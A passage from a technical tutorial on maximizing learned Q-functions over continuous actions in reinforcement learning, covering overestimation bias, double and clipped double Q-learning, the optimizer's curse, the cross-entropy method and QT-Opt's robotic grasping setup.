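# Strong and amortized maximization of learned Q-functions over continuous actions

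## Why does an agent with continuous actions need a maximizer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns from rewards which actions to take. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$ (such as joint angles and velocities, or a camera image), takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and arrives in a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

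Many methods learn a value for each action and derive the policy from these values. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Realistic problems have too many states to store these values in a table, so a neural network called the critic estimates them as $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value. When actions are continuous, finding that action is a separate problem. A maximizer is any procedure that returns an action with a high critic value in a given state.

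### The Bellman equation and its max

The Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action now equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. The agent stores its experience as transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, describe as a cache of fixed size that drops its oldest entries when full. Training draws random batches of this replay data, computes a training target for each transition,

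$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta'}(s',a'),$$

and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $y$. The weights $\theta'$ belong to a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly or at intervals and so keeps the target from moving with every update. The stored transition supplies everything in the target except $a'$. That action comes out of the maximization, and the agent may never have tried it.

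With five discrete actions, the network outputs five numbers and the program picks the largest. A robot arm with seven joints takes a torque at each joint, and a torque can have any value within a range, so the program can't list every action. A grid makes the list finite by allowing only a few levels per joint, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of joints. Lillicrap's group calculated that three levels (backwards, zero, forwards) already give $3^7 = 2187$ actions. Ten levels give $10^7$, or ten million, in every state, and are still coarse for a task that needs fine control. A plain grid also ignores the fact that neighbouring torques have similar effects. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) avoids the exponential growth by predicting the dimensions of the action one after another.

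Without a grid of actions to enumerate, taking the max means searching over actions for the critic's highest value at a fixed state. That value can have several peaks. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studies robotic grasping, where the value can be high for reaching towards either of two objects and low for reaching between them, so a procedure that only climbs uphill stops at whichever peak is nearer. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard for critics built from ReLU units (the standard piecewise-linear building block), which means that no known method runs in manageable time on every large network. Training also repeats the maximization for every transition in a batch, so a million updates on batches of 256 require 256 million maximizations, not counting those used to choose actions.

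### Where a maximizer acts

The agent maximizes the Q-function in three places: when computing training targets, when choosing actions during data collection (usually with added exploration noise), and when choosing actions at deployment, after learning has ended. Picking an overrated action has a different effect in each. In a training target, the critic learns the inflated value and passes it on to the targets of earlier states. During data collection, the agent tries the action and stores the disappointing outcome in the replay buffer, where it can correct the critic. At deployment, the agent only loses return.

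The same procedure can be used in all three places, but it need not be. QT-Opt uses the same sampling search to compute targets and to control real robots. Ryu et al. solve the maximization exactly or approximately for the targets, and optionally use a trained network instead for data collection and deployment. A claim that an agent uses a stronger maximizer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three places it refers to.

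Maximizers fall into three families. Search at decision time runs separately in each state, and either scores many candidate actions with the critic or climbs the critic's gradient from a starting action. A critic with a known maximum has a form restricted so that the best action can be computed directly. It can be a quadratic function of the action, for example, or interpolate between learned points, as in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025). A learned actor is a second network, trained across many states to output, in one forward pass, an action or a distribution over actions that the critic scores highly.

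The learned actor is an amortized maximizer because it spreads the computation of optimization over all the states it will meet. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) places actors in a wider class of methods that predict solutions to families of similar problems, and remarks that reinforcement learning relies on these methods almost exclusively for control. Lillicrap et al. (2015) gave the reason: they judged that running a new optimization at every time step was too slow to be practical with large critics.

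### What "stronger" means

Take a critic and freeze its weights. Give a maximizer a state $s$, and let $\hat a$ be the action it returns. Its shortfall is

$$\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,\hat a),$$

which is never negative. Maximizer strength is closeness to the maximum of the frozen critic: the smaller the shortfall, averaged over states, the stronger the maximizer. For a learned actor the same quantity is the amortization gap, a term that Amos takes from work on variational autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data). Freezing matters because, in a live training run, the maximizer helps to shape the critic. Two agents that train with different maximizers end up with different critics, and their scores on those critics are no longer comparable.

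Measuring the shortfall requires the true maximum, which is unknown for most critics. Ryu et al. find it for ReLU critics by rewriting the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints with one on/off variable per unit, and running a standard solver on it. The solver returns a provable global maximum, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units. Gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method (CEM), a form of repeated sampling, don't guarantee a global maximum. When the exact solution can't be computed in practice, the best action found by any available method is used instead, and the measured shortfall is then only a lower bound on the true one.

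A maximizer's strength is not the same as the amount of computation it uses. Amos timed a trained variational autoencoder against an ordinary gradient-based optimizer on 1,024 images. The network needed 0.4 milliseconds, and the optimizer took about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. The comparison did not involve a critic, but the same distinction applies to maximizing one. A maximizer trained in advance can choose actions quickly and still be strong, while a search can spend a lot of computation around the wrong peak.

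Strength also differs from true return, because the shortfall compares two of the critic's values and includes no measurement from the environment.

### Overestimation

Overestimation is the amount by which the critic's value for the chosen action exceeds the return that action really yields:

$$b(s,\hat a)=Q_\theta(s,\hat a)-Q^\pi(s,\hat a)$$

One can measure overestimation by running the policy, adding up the discounted rewards and comparing the sum with the critic's prediction. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, did this for DQN, the deep-learning version of Q-learning, on Atari games. In the six games they plotted, the predictions were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, the agent's score fell as the overestimation began.

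Maximizing over a critic's ratings causes overestimation because it tends to select actions that the critic rates too highly. Suppose that five actions are each worth exactly 10, and that the critic rates them 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11. The ratings are right on average, but their maximum is 11, so the training target is too high by $\gamma$, and the error spreads back to earlier states. Van Hasselt et al. point out that a uniform error would be harmless, since it wouldn't change the ranking of actions. The damage comes from errors that differ between states and actions.

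Actor-critic methods can overestimate values even though they have no explicit max. Kuznetsov (2023), in *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, explains that training first moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, then uses the actor's action in the target, and that these two steps together have the effect of a max. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, had already proved a version of this. If the critic does not, on average, underestimate the value of the policy that an ideal update would produce, then a small enough gradient step on the imperfect critic leads to overestimation. They also measured overestimation in DDPG, the actor-critic method from Lillicrap's group, on two simulated walking tasks, where the critic's average value over 10,000 states rose clearly above the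 policy's returns.

### Double and clipped double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, separates the choice of an action from its valuation. The agent keeps two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and picks one of them at random for each update. If the pick is $Q_1$, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_2\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\right),$$

and the roles swap for $Q_2$. In the example with five actions, $Q_1$ selects the action it rates at 11. The second critic has different errors and might rate that action at 9.8, and then 9.8 goes into the target. Luck in one critic no longer suffices to inflate the value.

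Double DQN, the 2015 adaptation of double Q-learning to deep networks, avoids training a second Q-function by selecting the action with the current network and evaluating it with the target network. Since the target network is an older copy of the current one, the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, returned to the original method and trained two Q-functions, each on its own batches. Their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. This supports the view that shared errors contribute to overestimation, but Atari actions are discrete, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for continuous actions.

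For continuous actions, Fujimoto's group first tried the counterpart of Double DQN and found little improvement, because an actor changes slowly and the current and target networks stay too much alike. Two actors with two critics did better but still overestimated. The critics learn from the same replay buffer, and each enters the other's targets, so they are not independent. In some states the second critic even rates the first actor's action higher than the first critic does. Their answer was clipped double Q-learning, the core of the algorithm TD3:

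$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\theta_i'}\!\left(s',\pi_{\phi}(s')\right)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the actor (TD3 uses a slowly changing copy of it, plus a little noise). Both critics train on this target, and a single actor learns to maximize only the first critic's value. The target can never exceed the one the first critic alone would give. Any remaining error is more likely to be an underestimate. Fujimoto's group prefer this because a policy avoids underestimated actions, so the values of those actions do not spread through the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues similarly that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation draws the actor towards actions with falsely high values.

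Algorithms that share the name differ in ways that matter for comparing experiments. In QT-Opt, both terms of the minimum are delayed copies of one critic, about 6,000 gradient steps apart, which presumably protects less against overestimation than two separately trained critics would. The algorithm in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) takes the minimum in the actor's objective as well as in the target, so the actor is trained to maximize the lower of the two estimates. Kuznetsov dropped the minimum and used each of two critics to evaluate actions from the policy component trained on the other critic. In preliminary runs on two tasks, this reduced overestimation but did not remove it, and a tuned baseline still did better.

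Underestimating a value is not always safer than overestimating it. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tests a small problem in which going right ends the episode with zero reward and going left leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards were slightly positive on average, plain Q-learning found the best policy fastest because its overestimates led it to go left, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Double Q-learning was fastest when the average reward was slightly negative.

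### The central question

The definition of overestimation, rearranged, gives the return of the chosen action:

$$Q^\pi(s,\hat a)=Q_\theta(s,\hat a)-b(s,\hat a)$$

With a frozen critic, a stronger maximizer by definition finds actions with higher estimated values. The return rises only if overestimation rises by less than the estimate does. For example, a weak maximizer might find an action with an estimated value of 8 and a true return of 7.5, while a strong one finds an action with an estimated value of 10. The second action's true return could be 9, which is better than the first, or 5, which is worse.

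Amos warns that a better optimizer can exploit optimistic inaccuracies in the critic and produce a worse policy on the real system. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) bounds the resulting policy error for policies that start from a pretrained one and shift probability towards actions the critic rates highly. If the critic is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound grows exponentially in $\beta\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours those actions. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't establish how large the error usually is. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the bound, but a small $\beta$ improves the policy little even when the critic is accurate. A maximizer uses only the critic's scores, and a good action and an overrated one can have the same score, so a stronger maximizer may find better actions, more of the critic's errors, or both.

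## How much critic error should a stronger maximizer find?

The simplest maximizer to analyse draws $n$ candidate actions at random from a proposal distribution, scores each with the critic, and returns the highest-scoring one. On a frozen critic, it grows stronger as $n$ rises. The amount of error it should find depends on how the critic's errors vary between actions, and can be large for one critic and small for another with a similar average error.

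### From zero-mean errors to a positive bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse overestimation in Q-learning. They treated the critic's value for each action as the true value plus a random error that averages zero:

$$\hat Q(a_i)=Q(a_i)+e_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[e_i]=0$$

The highest of the $n$ estimates is at least as high as the estimate of any single action, including the truly best one. Averaging over the errors gives

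$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat Q(a_i)\right]\;\ge\;\max_i \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(a_i)\right]=\max_i Q(a_i).$$

The maximum is a convex function, so this is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function evaluated at the average.

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the bias by assuming that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, and the training target by $\gamma$ times that. The bias is $\varepsilon/3$ with two actions and $2\varepsilon/3$ with five, and it approaches $\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows. Equal actions are the worst case, and the bias is zero if the best action leads the second best by more than $2\varepsilon$, because no error can then change the ranking. They expected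 the bias to be near the worst case in navigation tasks, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. Continuous control is probably more like navigation, since slightly different torques usually have similar values.

Bias can arise even if the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if $n$ actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with mean square $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$. In the earlier example of five actions worth 10, $C$ is 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.35, while the actual bias is 1. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows because it must hold even in the unlikely case where one action is badly underrated and all the others are slightly overrated by the same amount. In their simulation with independent, normally distributed errors, the bias rose with the number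 of actions.

### Gaussian errors and real differences

Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the bias never levels off. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the errors and $m_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With equally good actions, the expected overestimation is

$$\sigma\, m_n.$$

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $m_n$ as 1.54 for $n=10$ and 2.51 for $n=100$. Numerical integration gives 3.24 for $n=1{,}000$. The value never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which grows very slowly. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles the overestimation. Search produces only overestimation in this case, because all the actions have the same true value.

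Real actions differ. Suppose that the candidates' true values are also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and are independent of the errors. The critic's scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the highest of $n$ scores is $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m_n$ on average. When a score is the sum of two independent normal parts, each part accounts on average for a share of the score proportional to its variance. The true value therefore accounts for $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winning score, and the error for the rest:

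$$\mathbb{E}[Q(\hat a)]=\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_n,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat Q(\hat a)-Q(\hat a)]=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_n$$

The chosen action's true value and its overestimation both grow with $n$, in a fixed ratio. With $\tau=\sigma=1$, both rise from 1.09 at ten candidates to 2.29 at 1,000. When errors are twice as large as the differences in true value ($\sigma=2$), true value rises from 0.69 to 1.45 and overestimation from 2.75 to 5.80. In this model a stronger maximizer finds more error and still picks better actions, so growing overestimation alone doesn't show that the search has gone too far.

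The agent's regret, the gap between the chosen action's true value and that of the best candidate, also grows. With $\sigma=2$ it is 0.85 at ten candidates and 1.79 at 1,000, because a larger sample contains better actions that the noisy critic fails to pick. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a statistical study of choosing among options tested in randomized experiments, separates regret from bias in the winner's estimate and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce. Double Q-learning with independent critics, for example, removes the overestimation from the target but leaves the regret unchanged, because the first critic still chooses the action.

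Taking the minimum of several critics also reduces the bias, but the right number of critics depends on the strength of the maximizer. Lan and colleagues extended the uniform-error calculation to $N$ critics with independent errors and found that the bias in the target is

$$\gamma\varepsilon\left[1-2\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right].$$

For ten equally good actions, the formula gives a bias of $0.82\,\gamma\varepsilon$ with one critic, $0.46\,\gamma\varepsilon$ with two and almost zero with four. With 100 actions, four critics leave a bias of $0.43\,\gamma\varepsilon$, and it takes about seven to bring it near zero, so pessimism that suits a weak maximizer is too mild for a strong one. Since real critics share some of their errors, taking the minimum over them would remove less bias than the formula predicts.

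### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision-maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value and later compares the outcome with the estimate. The average disappointment is what reinforcement learning calls overestimation. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that it can't be negative. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^*$ the truly best one. Then

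$$\hat Q(\hat a)-Q(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(\hat a)-Q(a^*)\;\ge\;\hat Q(a^*)-Q(a^*).$$

The first step holds because no action is truly better than $a^*$, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than $\hat a$. The last expression is the error for one fixed action, which averages zero. The proof assumes only that each estimate is right on average, not that the errors are independent or follow a particular distribution.

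Smith and Winkler also found that real differences between alternatives reduce the expected disappointment but don't eliminate it, even when the decision-maker usually chooses correctly. They simulated three alternatives with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the expected disappointment at $\Delta=1$ from 0.22 to 0.54, although the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At $\Delta=2$, the corrected figure is 0.21, and the choice is correct in 92% of cases.

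*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the value estimate too optimistic but does not make the decision bad. Its example is a decision tree in which chance selects a situation, the decision-maker takes the option that looks best, and an analyst averages the apparent values over all situations. A Q-learning target similarly averages the maximum over actions across next states, so it has the same bias.

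Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. In the Gaussian model, this means multiplying every score by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. This makes the chosen action's estimated value unbiased, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the same action is chosen. The correction also requires knowing $\tau$ and $\sigma$. In simulations of experiments with noisy results, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that the correction stayed accurate as noise increased if the prior was right, but corrected too much if the true effects were larger than the prior assumed.

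The ranking does change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so a buyer who picks the box with the highest label gets fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds. The same mistake can happen with a critic that is accurate for familiar actions and unreliable for unfamiliar ones.

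### Rare, large errors

Suppose that 1% of candidates have a critic value of +10 and a true value of −5. The critic scores all the others correctly, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. If the sample contains no overrated candidate, which happens with probability $0.99^n$, the maximizer picks the best of $n$ normal draws. If it contains at least one, the maximizer picks an action worth −5. The expected true value is therefore

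$$0.99^n\,m_n-5\,(1-0.99^n).$$

Increasing the number of candidates from ten to 100 raises the chance of including an overrated one from 9.6% to 63% and lowers the expected true value from about 0.9 to about −2.3. The expected true value is highest with eight candidates. By 35 it has fallen to zero, the same as for a random choice among the correctly scored actions. The table compares this critic with the earlier Gaussian one ($\tau=\sigma=1$).

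| Candidates | Gaussian errors: critic's value | Gaussian errors: true value | Rare errors: critic's value | Rare errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With ten candidates, the two critics give almost the same results, so a test with a weak maximizer would hardly distinguish them. The average size of the errors doesn't explain the difference at larger $n$. The rare-error critic has a root-mean-square error of 1.5, but a Gaussian critic with $\sigma=1.5$ would still pick better actions as $n$ grew, with true values of 0.85, 1.39 and 1.80 at the three sample sizes. The rare errors' mean of +0.15 doesn't cause the harm either, since subtracting 0.15 from every score wouldn't change any choice.

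Whether stronger maximization helps depends on the average true value of the actions that receive a given score. Under Gaussian errors, a higher score always means a higher true value on average, so finding higher-scoring actions helps. Under the rare errors, this holds for ordinary scores but fails at +10, where every action is bad. A maximizer becomes harmful once it is strong enough to reach scores where a higher score means a lower true value on average.

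The reversal point depends on how rare the errors are, because a search with $n$ candidates will probably find errors that affect more than about one action in $n$. If only one candidate in 10,000 is overrated, searching 100 candidates gives an expected true value of about 2.4, close to what a perfect critic would achieve, but searching 10,000 gives about −1.7. An agent's good results with a small sample are therefore weak evidence that the same critic will work with a much larger sample.

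In experiments with artificial distributions, the benefit of searching more samples depended on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on reward models for language models, added random errors to random true values and picked the sample with the highest sum from up to 65,536 samples. With normal errors, the true value of the pick rose steadily with the number of samples. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, it never rose significantly above zero, the average of all samples. Because the errors were independent of the true values, the search was at worst useless. Search lowers the true value below average only if overrated actions also tend to be bad, as in the example with −5.

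Search can do harm even when the scores have a light tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the tail of the scores falls fast enough, the expected score of the best of $n$ samples grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound limits how far search can inflate the score, but not how much true value search can lose. The scores in the rare-error example satisfy the same condition, and search still does harm there.

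### Why errors grow away from the data

Training fits the critic only at the state-action pairs in the replay buffer, so its values for other actions depend on how the network generalizes. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed the effect of this with ten actions whose true values were equal in each state. They fitted a separate polynomial to each action's true values at some of the states, leaving a different gap for each action. Although the data contained no noise, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value in almost every state. More flexible polynomials passed through every data point but were less accurate in the gaps, and overestimation increased. A critic for continuous actions also takes the action as an input, so gaps between the tried actions should have a similar effect to these gaps between states.

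Suppose a robot has tried torques up to half of the motor's limit, and more torque has always brought more reward. Torque near the limit would make the robot fall, but the data contain no falls, so a critic that continues the trend gives its highest value to the maximum torque. The critic can make this mistake even with low training error, which measures accuracy only on the torques the robot has tried. A weak maximizer that samples near actions in the data will rarely propose the maximum torque, but one that searches the full range will find it easily.

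### Nearby actions and the number of dimensions

The calculations with $m_n$ assume that each candidate has its own independent error. But a critic is a continuous function of the action, so two nearly identical torques have nearly identical errors. Smith and Winkler gave an example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, with two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, so choosing it leads to overestimation on average. If the errors are always equal, the higher estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears.

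More generally, if every pair of Gaussian errors has correlation $\rho$, one can split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally and averages zero, so only the individual part matters, and the overestimation for equally good actions becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and 100 candidates, it is $0.79\,\sigma$ instead of $2.51\,\sigma$. Candidates from a narrow proposal distribution therefore expose much less error than the same number spread across the whole range. They also find fewer real improvements, because nearby actions have similar true values too.

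Correlation is less reassuring near a peak of the true Q-function, where the true value changes very little with the action. Even a gentle slope in the error can then determine where the critic's peak lies. Suppose the true value falls by $\tfrac{h}{2}\delta^2$ at a distance $\delta$ from the best action, and the error adds $g\delta$. The critic's peak then lies at $\delta=g/h$. Moving there from the best action raises the critic's value by $g^2/(2h)$ and lowers the true value by the same amount. The loss is small if $g$ is small, but the extra precision of a stronger maximizer doesn't help at this scale.

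With more action dimensions, there are more independent errors for a maximizer to find. As a rough model, divide the range of each joint into five cells, and let the error be constant within a cell and independent between cells. One joint has five independent errors, so even a perfect maximizer finds an overestimation of only $1.16\,\sigma$ among equally good actions. Seven joints have $5^7=78{,}125$ cells, and the limit rises to about $4.3\,\sigma$. A hundred evenly spread candidates would cover all five cells on one joint and find the full $1.16\,\sigma$. On seven joints, almost all of them would land in different cells, and they would find about $2.5\,\sigma$, more than twice as much.

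Higher dimension also gives the maximizer more real differences to exploit, so it doesn't necessarily make search harmful. Poor data coverage is the more serious problem. If the data cover the middle 80% of each joint's range, they cover 80% of the actions for one joint but only $0.8^7$, or 21%, for seven. About four in five candidates drawn uniformly from the full range then fall outside the data in at least one dimension. A proposal distribution that stays near the tried actions avoids most of these candidates, but it also misses any good actions among those it avoids.

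### Compounding through training targets

Overestimates also accumulate during training, because each target builds on the critic's earlier values. Suppose that the critic's values are too high by $B$ in every state, and that each maximization adds a further bias $b$. The new targets are then too high by $\gamma(B+b)$. Starting from $B=0$, the bias is $\gamma b$ after one round of learning and $\gamma b+\gamma^2 b$ after two, and it approaches

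$$\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\gamma^3 b+\dots=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is $99b$, half of which accumulates within 69 rounds, so even a small error per step matters. For equally good actions and Gaussian errors with $\sigma=0.1$, $b$ is 0.15 at ten candidates, 0.25 at 100 and 0.32 at 1,000, and the accumulated biases are about 15, 25 and 32. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no true return can exceed 100, so these biases are large relative to any return the agent could earn.

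The calculation assumes that every maximization adds the same bias and that data never correct the error. An episode that ends after a few steps shortens the sum, because the last state has no next action to maximize over. New experience can also correct the critic, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed dataset and gets no new experience. If the targets are exact, $b$ is zero, so there is no bias to compound, and more candidates never make the resulting policy worse.

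The accumulated bias is harmful because $b$ is larger in states where many actions have similar values than in states where one action is clearly best. A uniform bias would be harmless. Suppose one state has ten actions each worth exactly 10, and another has one action worth 11 and the rest far worse. With $\sigma=1$, the first state appears to be worth 11.54 and the second 11, so an agent that can choose between them goes to the first, which is worse.

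Thrun and Schwartz worked out when such errors prevent an agent from finding a goal. In their model, the only reward is 1 for entering the goal, so the correct values shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from it. Let $c=\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ be the largest bias that uniform errors can cause in one maximization. The final step to the goal has value 1, and the step before it gets a target of $\gamma(1+c)$. If this target exceeds 1, being further from the goal looks better than being next to it. In this worst case, learning should fail whenever $\gamma>1/(1+c)$. With five actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit is $\gamma=0.968$. On a 60-step path, an agent with five actions needs $\varepsilon$ below 0.0094 whatever the discount factor, even if all the later values are correct.

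They tested the prediction with a simulated robot that had five actions and had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With their most successful function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the less successful neural networks often produced values 10 or more above the targets, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

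## How does sampling-based search work, and what did QT-Opt show?

The simplest proposal distribution for the best-of-$n$ maximizer is uniform over all allowed actions, which gives uniform random search. The evaluations can run in parallel, and the critic can have any shape. If the near-best actions fill a fraction $p$ of the action space, the search misses all of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

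The fraction $p$ shrinks quickly as the number of action dimensions grows. If the near-best actions span a fifth of the range in each dimension, at least one of 16 candidates lands in this region 97% of the time when the action has one dimension. With four dimensions, the region fills only $0.2^4=0.16\%$ of the space, and the chance falls to 2.5%.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses the scores of early candidates to decide where to draw later ones. Each round has four steps:

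1. Draw $N$ candidate actions from the proposal distribution, usually a Gaussian.
2. Score each candidate with the critic.
3. Keep the $M$ best candidates, called the elites.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites.

The next round draws from the refitted Gaussian. *Follow the Winners* (2026) gives the general rule for the refit: choose the distribution under which the elites are most likely, which is the same as minimizing a cross-entropy. For a Gaussian over one action dimension, the solution is the elites' mean and variance:

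$$\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\text{elites}}a_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\text{elites}}(a_i-\mu)^2$$

After a fixed number of rounds, the maximizer returns either the mean of the last Gaussian or the best candidate it has scored.

CEM can settle on the wrong peak. Take a critic over a single action between −1 and 1 with a broad peak of height 0.8 at $a=-0.4$ and a narrow peak of height 1 at $a=0.7$:

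$$Q(a)=\max\left(0.8-|a+0.4|,\;1-10\,|a-0.7|\right)$$

Let CEM draw eight candidates per round and keep three. The first round is roughly uniform, and the elites are in bold.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: action | −0.90 | **−0.60** | **−0.50** | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.71** | 0.95 |
| Round 1: critic's value | 0.30 | **0.60** | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 | **0.90** | −0.55 |
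| Round 2: action | −1.00 | **−0.66** | **−0.42** | **−0.22** | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Round 2: critic's value | 0.20 | **0.54** | **0.78** | **0.62** | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The best candidate of the first round, 0.71, is on the high, narrow peak. But the other two elites are on the broad one, so the refitted Gaussian has mean −0.13 and standard deviation 0.60. A draw from it has about a 1% chance of landing where the narrow peak rises above 0.8. The second-round candidates in the table are a typical sample from this Gaussian, and all three elites are on the broad peak. The next Gaussian has mean −0.43 and standard deviation 0.18, which puts the narrow peak more than six standard deviations away. If CEM stops here and returns the mean, its action has a value of 0.77, although it had already evaluated an action with a value of 0.9. Returning the best candidate from all rounds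 would recover that action, but the search would still have moved away from the maximum.

Larger samples don't remove the problem, because CEM favours the peak with more actions above the elite threshold. With 64 uniform candidates and six elites, about 70% of the elites would still lie on the broad peak on average. Missing the narrow peak is an advantage, however, if that peak is an error in the critic. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which uses CEM to plan action sequences with a learned model of the environment, notes that CEM also becomes harder to apply as the action space grows.

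### Gradient ascent on the action

The other common search starts from one action and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest:

$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\eta\,\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a_k)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the critic's weights stay fixed. If a step takes the action outside the allowed range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit. *GUARD* (2026) uses this gradient to steer robot policies for dexterous manipulation and describes it as a local direction towards actions with a higher predicted return.

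In the example with two peaks, small gradient steps from any start below about 0.58 end at the broad peak. Starts above 0.58, which make up 21% of the range, lead to the high one. With eight random starts, at least one reaches the high peak 85% of the time, while eight random candidates without gradient steps have only a 15% chance of including one that scores above 0.8. Gradient steps take more computation, since each one needs the critic's value and its gradient. They also need a slope, which a binary choice such as opening or closing a gripper doesn't provide.

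### QT-Opt's grasping system

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested CEM at large scale in 2018 with QT-Opt, a Q-learning system without an actor. Seven robot arms learned to pick objects out of a bin, using a camera over the shoulder, the gripper's height and whether it was open. A successful grasp earned a reward of 1, and each earlier time step cost 0.05. At each of up to 20 steps, the robot chose an action

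$$a=(\mathbf t,\mathbf r,g_{\text{open}},g_{\text{close}},e),$$

where $\mathbf t$ is the gripper's displacement in three dimensions, $\mathbf r$ encodes a rotation about the vertical axis as a sine and a cosine, $g_{\text{open}}$ and $g_{\text{close}}$ are binary gripper commands, and $e$ ends the episode.

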